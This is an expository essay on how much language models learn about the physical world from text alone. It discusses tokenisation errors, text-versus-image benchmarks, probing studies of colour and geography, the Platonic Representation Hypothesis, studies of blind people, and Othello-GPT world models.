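Tokens create a similar difficulty within text. For years, language models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the model receives tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and never the separate letters. But each token always stands for the same letters, so the tokens still determine the spelling. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could store how many r's each token contains and add them up, which gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. However, it has to learn those counts from text in which people seldom spell words out, whereas a model that read single letters would not need them.

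It is unclear how many of these mistakes tokens cause. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors depended strongly on how often the letter occurred in the word and only weakly on how the word was split. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several small open models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Some of them answered "1" almost every time, which suggests that they weren't counting. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly, but that small changes, such as an extra r in the word, still caused errors in some of them in November 2025. Its examples come from a few deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they don't show how common such errors are.

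### The same question as text and as a picture

Many current models accept both text and images, so researchers can give one model the same problem in both forms. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for chess positions, molecules, music and networks of connected points, each of which already has two standard notations. A chess position can be a picture of the board or a line of letters and digits, and a molecule can be a diagram or a string of symbols. On 3,200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 answered 80.4% correctly from text and 63.2% from pictures, and it gave the same answer to both forms only 62.7% of the time. Tang and colleagues traced some of the models' errors to misread pictures and others to tokens that split the written notation badly.

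Misreading can't fully explain why models do worse when text is given as an image. Lau and colleagues printed mathematics problems as black text on a white background and gave the images to several models. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, solved 75.5% of the problems as text and 70.9% as images. When it first copied the words out of the image and then worked from its copy, it solved 76.4%. It could evidently read the problems and do the mathematics, but it did worse when working directly from the image. The gap persists in stronger models. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% on graduate-level science questions as text and 77.8% as images.

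Lau and colleagues also emphasise that the model had read the problem correctly in 92% of the cases where it answered an image wrongly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model read nearly all the problems correctly and got about a quarter of them wrong even when they were given as text. The comparison with the model's own copies is much better evidence.

The gap between models' scores on text and on images of the same text probably reflects how the models were trained. Lau and colleagues selected problems that a model solved as text but failed as images, and trained it further on the image versions. One variant of this training raised a small model's score on images of mathematics problems from 37.3% to 43.9%, close to its 45.1% on text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that several models lost more than 60 percentage points on school mathematics when the text was presented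 as an image. But when the images showed pages from actual documents, almost all the models answered one set of questions better from the images than from the text.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with matching pictures. Every model became less accurate, by 8.3% on average for the Claude models and by more than 35% for many of the weaker open ones. Adding blank images of the same size to the original text changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the extra length did not cause the drop. However, the pictures do not match the words perfectly, since a picture of a dog also shows its breed and might stand for "dog", "pet" or "spaniel".

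These experiments show that a model can have a skill in one encoding and only part of it in another. They do not show that models learn better from text, because the models began with much more practice at reasoning in text. The experiments also vary the format of the question, whereas Chalmers's claim is about the format of the training data. Chalmers was right that translation is easy, at least for printed text, since the models copied out the text in the images almost perfectly, but they did not use that ability without a prompt.

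### Text as a projection of the world

Web pages contain many measurements and some drawings in the form of code, but nobody writes out everything they see dot by dot, and most text consists of descriptions, stories, arguments and instructions. How much a model can learn from text therefore depends mainly on how much information about the world these contain.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was then its chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and experiences lead them to write what they do, so a system that predicts their words well enough has to learn about those causes. In another conversation that year, he called text a projection of the world.

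A shadow is a projection, and comparing text to one shows both the strength and the weakness of Sutskever's view. A tin can casts a round shadow from one angle and a rectangular one from another, and we learn much more about its shape from both shadows than from either alone. A hospital scanner likewise builds a three-dimensional image from many flat X-rays. Text comes from millions of writers who describe the same world from different positions, so a model can combine their accounts to learn more than any one of them reports. But a scanner works because its rays pass through every part of the body, whereas no amount of text will reveal a feature of the world that doesn't affect what anyone writes. Sutskever's argument also requires the model to predict tokens "well enough", and a model can predict most tokens quite well without knowing the rare physical details that would improve its guesses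 about the rest.

One reply to Sutskever is that text is a summary of the world rather than a neutral projection of it. People wrote it after looking at things, dividing them into objects and deciding what was worth mentioning. If recordings of the world taught a network as much with the same amount of computing, developers would have little reason to prefer human writing to random sound and video. Finzi and colleagues say their measure helps explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than training on images. Text may work so well because its writers have already done much of the learning, but it contains only what they noticed and chose to record.

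In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, LeCun bases his argument on knowledge that isn't written down. He says people can imagine a water bottle turned through 90 degrees without using words. He thinks they also acquire most of their knowledge without words, by observing and handling things. He also says that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no AI system could do the same. This comparison, like the one in his essay with Browning, changes both the medium and the learning method.

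Things that nobody bothers to write down may still leave traces in text. Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA, a Google chatbot that had learned from text, that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke". The model took "it" to mean the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, it took "it" to mean the violin. Few people would write down a rule about bowling balls and violins, but the web has many stories about things that break. Two examples can't establish how far this ability goes, but they show that a model can learn some unwritten things from text.

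Some things are harder to describe. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Sean Trott says he has never read a description of a face that really fits, unless it compares the face with one he knows. Pain is also hard to put into words, so doctors use a questionnaire that offers patients terms such as "throbbing" and "burning". English speakers name smells much less consistently than sights, but the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, are equally consistent with both. What text omits therefore depends partly on who writes it and in which language.

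Trott also identifies a problem with testing for the limits of text. An examiner has to question a text-only model in words and get its answers in words. If words can express the whole task, a model could in principle have learned the task from words, even if it uses a method that no person would. Anything that words cannot express at all will never appear on the test. The ceiling claim is therefore harder to test, but it can still be tested. A face is very hard to describe in words, for example, but a photograph of one can easily be encoded as three million numbers. An examiner could give a text-only model the numbers for two photographs and ask whether they show the same person. If the model failed, its training might have lacked the necessary content, or it might never have practised with that encoding. Further training on pictures in this format would help to determine which.

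### How much a child sees

LeCun also argues from the quantity of data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. The largest language models of 2024 had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By these estimates, the child has received about 58 times as much data as the models.

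The least certain number is the rate for the optic nerves. According to Tho Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*, LeCun calculated it from two eyes, a million nerve fibres per eye, and ten bytes per fibre per second. The ten bytes are hard to justify. In 2006, neuroscientists at the University of Pennsylvania recorded from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 million bytes a second for two eyes, which is an eighth of LeCun's figure. LeCun has since changed his totals. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said in 2026 that the child's data and all the text on the internet each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

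| Version | Child's visual input | Text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun in 2024 | 57.6 million s × 20 million bytes/s ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 58 |
| The same with the 2006 estimate for the eye | 57.6 million s × 2.5 million bytes/s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 7 |
| LeCun in 2026 | about 10¹⁴ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes | about 1 |

By the newest figures, the child no longer has more data than the language model. LeCun's conclusion now depends less on the amount of data than on its content, which for the child includes how objects move, fall and collide.

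Even a large difference in bytes would have proved little, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes at LeCun's original rate. By his measure that equals 36 billion tokens, or more than 600 years of reading, yet the child learns almost nothing from it. Fridman raised a related objection, that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied, as Le records it, that a system needs redundancy to learn by predicting one part of its data from another. He is right that nothing can learn to predict pure noise, so some redundancy is useful, but not every repeated byte adds something to learn. LeCun also told Fridman that ten years of attempts to learn from video by predicting its missing parts had largely failed, which is why he favours a different training objective. Evidently, plentiful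 visual data is not enough without a suitable way to learn from it.

Counting words instead of bytes reverses the comparison. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, estimates in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* that a child hears about 10 million words a year, or 100 million by age ten. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion, 5,000 times as many. Ng agrees that most human experience has nothing to do with language, but thinks the quantity of text partly makes up for what each piece leaves out.

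Children born blind are a more direct problem for the argument from quantity. They receive none of the visual data in LeCun's sum, yet they learn to speak and reason, acquire common sense about objects, and learn a good deal about how things look, so visual data cannot be necessary for understanding the physical world. LeCun can reply that blind children still hear, touch and move, and that he requires contact with some reality, which he says could even be a simulation. This reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the argument from the optic nerve, because a blind child who can push a cup off a table and hear it land has that contact while receiving far fewer bytes than a sighted child.

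## What text-trained models recover about colour, space and other perceived things

A text-only model learns everything it knows about colours, places and sounds from words, whereas blind children learn about appearances only partly from what others say. Since about 2021, researchers have been measuring how much these models learn this way. They often examine the network's representations as well as its answers, because a correct answer may only repeat a sentence from the training text.

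### How to read a network and compare two spaces

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers, with thousands of entries in a large model. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some fact from that list.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, a and b, and we want to know whether they carry information about latitude. The network gives (5, 2) for Oslo, (2, 2) for Cairo and (0, 4) for Quito, whose latitudes are about 60, 30 and 0 degrees. The formula

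latitude = 10a − 5b + 20

fits all three cities. This shows nothing yet, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three latitudes. The real test is a city that played no part in the fitting. For Madrid the network gives (4, 4), so the probe's answer is 40 − 20 + 20 = 40, and Madrid does lie about 40 degrees north. If the probe does this well on hundreds of new cities, the representations carry information about latitude. Researchers usually report a score called R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average.

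Another method, *representational similarity analysis*, compares two whole spaces. For each space, we list how far apart every pair of items is, and then check whether the two lists put the pairs in the same order. Here is an invented example with four colours:

| Pair | Difference according to people | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| green–blue | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
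| orange–green | 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| red–blue | 8 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| red–green | 9 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| orange–blue | 10 | 6 | 1.1 | 6 |

The orders agree except that two pairs have changed places. Spearman's rank correlation turns this into a number. If there are n pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.94.

A value of 1 means that the distances in the two spaces have the same rank order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The comparison uses only distances, so the spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. The researcher must match each word to its colour beforehand, so a high score shows only that the two arrangements are similar and does not solve the compass problem of linking words to things.

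### Colours, directions, maps and sounds

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the representations of English colour words in several language models of the time, including BERT, with the positions of coloured chips in CIELAB. Distance in this colour space roughly matches how different two colours look to people. The two spaces corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of this difference seemed to come from how people use the words, such as how often a colour word occurs in fixed combinations.

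In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a language model could attach its words to a new kind of input after a few examples. They wrote out small grids as text, each with one square marked, labelled some of them "left", and then tested the model on "right". They did the same with colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue. GPT-2 mostly failed, but the largest GPT-3 model correctly applied several words that the examples had not covered. It might have remembered similar grids from its training text, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the directions together, which made the usual labels wrong but kept the relations between them. GPT-3 did much better on this test than in a control with randomly assigned labels. This is good evidence that the model had learned how the directions are related and needed only a few examples to work out how they had been rotated.

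In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. For places around the world, the predictions had an R² of about 0.9. Other probes could date historical figures, works of art and news headlines. Probes trained on larger models were more accurate. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of a probe's training, the probe's predictions for that country got worse, so some of its accuracy came from learning roughly where each country is rather than from a single map that covers them all.

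Raja Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT models text descriptions of two sounds, colours or tastes and asked how similar they were. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six domains tested: pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, had no particular advantage on colour. Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. The results are less informative about how a model gets that information, since textbooks describe both the colour wheel and the octave.

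### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may never use it. The probe may even supply most of the information itself. If the representation of "Oslo" records only that the city is in Norway, a probe can learn that Norwegian places lie at a latitude of about 60 degrees, even though nothing in the model corresponds to a map.

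In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels to see whether it learns those too. If it does, its success is better evidence about the probe than about the network. This check identifies probes that are too powerful, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that probes do pick up information a model doesn't need. They trained networks on language tasks for which certain features of the sentences were irrelevant, and probes could often read those features anyway.

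We can test directly whether the model uses a representation by changing it and watching the output. In the example with cities, we could add 1 to the first number for Madrid, which moves the probe's answer from 40 to 50 degrees. If the model relies on that number, it should now describe Madrid as farther north. If only the probe's answer changes, the model was not using it.

In a 2024 experiment of this kind, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui looked for directions in a model's representations that correspond to properties such as a person's year of birth, then pushed the representations along them. As they pushed harder, the model gave the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, as 1929, then 1957, then 1968. They found such directions for several numerical properties in every model they examined. This meets one of the conditions for the strong kind of world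 model, that the representation helps to cause what the network does. The experiment supports the work on dates and maps better than the work on colour, because nobody perceives a year of birth and people often write it down. Researchers have also done well-known experiments of this type on models of board games.

The objection therefore applies fully to Abdou and colleagues' comparison of colour spaces, because they measured the representations without altering them. It applies much less to Patel and Pavlick, whose model had to use the relations between directions to answer. Marjieh and colleagues also tested answers, so their models clearly used some relevant information, though we don't know in what form.

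### Where the match with people is weaker

Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that comparisons like these can bear on the philosophical dispute. If an ungrounded model and a grounded one represent a concept in the same way, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for that concept. If they represent it differently, they can't be equally good models of the human mind.

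*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. One survey asked, for example, how pleasant or exciting the thing was and how easily people could picture it. The other asked how strongly they experienced it through each of six senses and each of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions. At first the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how strongly *human beings* experience each thing.

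People don't agree perfectly on such questions, so for each model and each kind of rating, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model matched a person less well than another person did. They found no evidence of a worse match in 16 of 28 comparisons on questions that did not ask about a particular sense or movement, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movements. Those six sense and movement comparisons all involved GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, matched people less well than other people did on every sense and every part of the body.

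How closely the models' ratings match people's depends heavily on what is being rated. The study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports a correlation above 0.90 between GPT-3.5's ratings of how pleasant things are and people's. For how strongly people experience things by sight, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions with the foot or leg, it was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

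Xu and colleagues think that training on images explains much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. GPT-4 improved most on the ratings most closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation explained about 70% of the variation in its gains. For Google's Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 was also a newer model, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained either one. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Xu and colleagues cite this result to support their finding that language models have trouble with the senses and movement, but it also suggests that a model can catch up without images, which counts against their explanation.

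A poor match may also reflect difficulty with the rating task. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave the task to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, slightly worse than guessing. A complete lack of exposure to images can't explain this result. Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on human ratings. On a large set of words, its match with people, measured by representational similarity analysis, rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

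Training on Dutch ratings also raised the match for English words from 0.192 to 0.577. The match for movements improved too, from 0.105 to 0.345, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. These gains must have relied on information the model had already learned, and it had evidently learned more about the senses than its first ratings showed. However, training on the same information as questions and answers helped very little with the rating task, and the model did no better than before on five of the eleven kinds of experience. As with reinforcement learning, the training task mattered as well as the information.

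These results fit a doubt raised in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues in which Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience is already embedded in language and whether the two can be separated at all. The human ratings illustrate the problem because they record what people see, hear and feel as numbers, which anyone can add to a text. Text-only models may have lacked this information because few people write down how strongly they experience a flower by smell, even though they could.

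The gap extends to abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models to repeat two psychological experiments in which people list the properties of such concepts. The properties the models listed differed consistently from the ones people gave. The study also examined Google's Gemma models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It found features related to the senses, internal states and social life. The presence of these features alone would have been a poor guide to the models' behaviour, as the objection to probes would lead us to expect.

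### What reading prepares a model to see

Language models can also draw by writing code that a computer turns into a picture. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked models to draw shapes, objects and scenes, such as a row of bicycles or a car-shaped cake. MIT's *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models* (2024) reports that the drawings got better when the researchers asked the models to improve them. The researchers then trained a computer vision system on the finished drawings, without any photographs, and it learned to recognise what was in real photographs. It did better than systems trained on other collections of computer-generated images.

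The models must have learned enough about the shapes and arrangement of objects to make useful pictures. Only the vision system, which was trained on those pictures, learned to see. The language models sometimes failed to recognise people's versions of the same drawings, even some that showed things they could draw themselves. The researchers had no access to the language models' training data, so they could not tell whether the models had learned about shapes and arrangement from descriptions, drawing code or both.

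Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, avoided that problem by training their own models. They first trained a language model on text, then connected it to a vision network. They trained the connection on a million captioned images, then the whole system on 3.5 million examples, about two million of which included images. They varied only the text used in the first stage, so they could measure how different kinds of text affect what a model can later do with images.

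In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained 16 language models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. On tests such as counting objects and judging where things are, the best models were trained either on text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. When the researchers mixed the sources, a little descriptive text was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Increasing the share of reasoning text kept improving the results until it made up about 75% of the mixture.

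Reading code helps a model more than reading about what things look like, which Han and colleagues explain by separating perception from reasoning. A question about a picture often requires both, such as noticing the chairs and then counting them. The benefit for reasoning appeared with three different vision networks, including one that had learned only from images. Perception depended more on the vision network and on later training with pictures. When they removed the examples that trained perception, the system's performance fell most on reading text in images and on simple questions about the images' content.

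There is good evidence that text teaches models to reason about pictures, but it is less certain which mixture of training text works best. Across the mixtures Han and colleagues compared, the average score varied only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and they used the same random seed throughout, so some differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. They also show that models can answer some supposedly visual questions by relying on language. Their results support the view that text alone teaches a model a great deal that is useful for seeing, but that recognising what is in a picture requires pictures.

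### Do models of words and models of pictures converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever medium they learn from. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. In their view, text and images are different shadows of one world, an idea similar to Sutskever's remark about projections. If the hypothesis is true, the choice of medium matters much less than critics of text-only models suppose.

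Huh and colleagues tested it with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model the captions. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly. If A and B are these two sets of k neighbours, the score is

|A ∩ B| / k,

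averaged over all the pairs. A score of 1 means that the two models always choose the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had higher scores.

A prompt can also raise the score. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave captions to Qwen3 models, which had learned only from text, and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. The researchers averaged each model's representations over the continuation it wrote. Asking the largest model to "see" brought its representations closer to those of a model trained only on images and further from those of a model trained only on sounds. Asking it to "hear" had the opposite effect.

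One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. Without a special prompt, the model wrote that the dish was popular in Thailand and neighbouring countries, and one of the caption's nearest neighbours was a species of lizard from Sri Lanka. When asked to see, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes. Wang and colleagues also found that the visual details had to fit the scene. Removing the sensory words from the model's text lowered the score, but so did adding ten random visual words to a caption.

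This shows that a text-only model knows what many things look like and may not use that knowledge unless asked. It is weaker evidence of anything like mental imagery. The researchers averaged the representations over the model's own words, so a text about rice and omelettes was bound to resemble other texts about food. They also changed the prompt and the written text rather than an internal state. The practical benefit was small. When a model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the pictures raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%, or about 55 more correct answers out of 2,334.

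The convergence hypothesis has since met stronger criticism. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that 1,024 pairs are too few to show a detailed match. In such a small collection, two models may choose the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. For example, if the collection contains only two pictures of cars, both models will choose each car as the other's nearest neighbour. In a collection of millions, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model may choose a caption about a car of the same make.

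Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection. With 1,024 pairs, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135, sharing on average between one and two of their ten neighbours. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance but amounts to fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred. A larger collection makes the test stricter, but two models of the same medium kept a stable score as the collection grew. The score for images and text also stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the models still agreed on broad categories. Among more recent language models, the more capable ones no longer matched vision models more closely.

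Part of the mismatch must come from the captions, which usually don't mention the angle of the photograph. Koepke and colleagues tried richer captions, but these did not produce a detailed match either. Comparisons of language models with people show a similar loss of detail. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study in which models' representations reproduced the boundaries of human categories but lost fine distinctions that people make within them.

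Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found another problem: larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. To correct for this, they compared the real scores with scores from data shuffled so that items no longer corresponded. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare whole spaces. Nearest neighbours still overlapped, but the distances to them did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which things are close to each other.

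Koepke and colleagues doubt that this surviving agreement is local, since ten neighbours out of about a thousand still pick out broad categories. Others question the negative result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they look at neighbours or the whole space. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that the correction reversed the trend with model size in one family of models. But when the researchers prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction, so they consider convergence of whole spaces an open question. So far, there is good evidence that text models and image models agree about broad categories, but little evidence that they share a detailed representation of the world.

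### People who have never seen, and people who have just begun to

In 2019 the psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults know about the appearance of animals. Twenty people blind from birth ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. They agreed substantially with sighted people on everything except colour.

The pattern of blind people's answers in a study by Kim and colleagues suggests that they work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are mammals, for example, can infer that they have fur, but not its colour. Remembered descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", can't be the main source of what blind people know. If they were, blind people should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. When the researchers asked sighted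 people to put the features into words, colour was the easiest, but it was also the feature that blind and sighted people disagreed about most.

Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a 2021 study in which Kim and others asked blind and sighted people about the colours of objects. Sighted people agreed more with one another about an object's usual colour than blind people did. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both thought this more likely for two fire engines than for two pairs of trousers, and they gave similar reasons. Some blind participants believed that polar bears are black to absorb heat, while nearly all the sighted ones said that white fur hides them in the snow. Those blind participants were wrong about the fur, but their explanation was sensible, and the skin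 under a polar bear's fur is black.

Blind people can understand a good deal about colour, including why things have the colours they do. This counts against the strong claim that knowledge of what a sense reveals must come from that sense. It doesn't show that text alone would be enough, since blind people have their other senses, and Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable. Kim and colleagues also think that blind people learn differently from text-trained systems, because blind people fit what they hear into a theory of causes. The studies of models described here don't test this directly. A model trained on many statements that bananas are yellow might have reliable knowledge of the colour but a poor grasp of the reason for it, while a blind person might have the opposite strengths.

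In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested Molyneux's question with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth until surgery. Within two days of the operation, the patients felt or saw an object like a toy building block, then chose the matching object from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the first object and the choices, and 92% of the time when they saw both. When they felt the first object and had to recognise it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

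The answer to Molyneux's question appears to be no. The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients may have told the objects apart by some simple visual difference without yet seeing their three-dimensional shape, so they would have had no seen shape to compare with the felt one. He suggested letting patients move around the objects, or using flat shapes with raised edges. Patients who took the test again did much better without training on the task, in one case after only five days. Ordinary experience of seeing things while handling them was apparently enough.

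The models that Han and colleagues connected to a vision network are roughly comparable to these patients, because they also had extensive knowledge from one source before they received pictures and had to learn how the two fit together. Nobody can measure how much touch had prepared the patients, because there is no comparison group of people who gained sight without ever having touched anything. Researchers can make the equivalent comparison with models. Han and colleagues trained language models on between zero and 100 billion tokens of text before giving them pictures, and the models trained on more text generally did better on questions about pictures.

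## How the learning method changes what a model learns

Critics who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" are naming its training objective. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the objective does not describe how the trained model works. He compares training to evolution, which built human brains by favouring whatever helped people survive and have children. A person doing a sum still thinks about numbers, not about having children, and a monk can choose celibacy.

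Alexander's closer comparison is with the brain. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. The best way to predict what a tiger will do is to know something about tigers, so a brain that learns this way ends up with a model of the world. If learning by prediction doesn't stop people from understanding, it can't by itself stop a language model. Alexander also cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude decides where to end a line of text. Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six dimensions and compares such numbers by rotating the curves, a method that would be hard to guess from the training objective.

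The argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from the objective alone that a model cannot understand, an inference Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. But it shows only that a model trained on prediction could learn a world model. Alexander writes that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model", yet evolution produced reflexes as well as reasoning, and training could produce a large set of shortcuts. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, expects the shortcuts. He argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that a model trained on next-token prediction keeps only the information that helps it predict the next token. If something easier than a world model predicts well enough, a network will probably learn that instead. Neither Alexander's guess nor Spiegel's follows from the objective, and the evidence comes mostly from networks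 small enough to examine closely.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A record of the game lists only the squares played, such as A4 or H6. To tell from this record which moves are legal, a reader has to work out each disc's current colour, which may have changed many times.

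In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each square was a token, and the network was not told that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. After training, its first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memory cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

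They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe, itself a small neural network, misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on the same layer of an untrained network. Simpler probes that used only a weighted sum of the activity misclassified more than 20%, which raised the worry that the more powerful probe was computing part of the board state itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed that worry by changing the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so its predictions depend on whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a weighted sum was enough to recover the board state.

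To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe reported a different colour for one chosen square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal ones it predicted as errors. The network averaged 2.68 errors before its activity was changed and 0.12 afterwards. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore had a representation of the board and used it to choose moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

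Spiegel objects that Othello is a poor guide to language because the moves completely determine the board, while there is no reason to think that descriptions completely determine the physical world. He is right that the experiment is weak evidence about how much information text contains. But it is a good test of the learning method. Since the moves determine the board, missing information can't explain any fault in what the network learned.

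### Shortcuts inside the board model

Later researchers found such a fault when they took the network apart. It worked out the board with many small rules, each about a few squares. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of these rules. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the other player's. This is often correct, because a disc on A4 often traps the discs next to it in that row. But A4 may have been legal because it trapped discs along a diagonal, in which case the row may not change.

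A person who knows Othello applies one rule about trapped lines everywhere, whereas the network has many partial versions of that rule, whose mistakes mostly cancel out. The researchers could not rule out that it had also learned the general rule. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. A network can therefore have both shortcuts and a world model, because it can use the shortcuts to keep the world model up to date.

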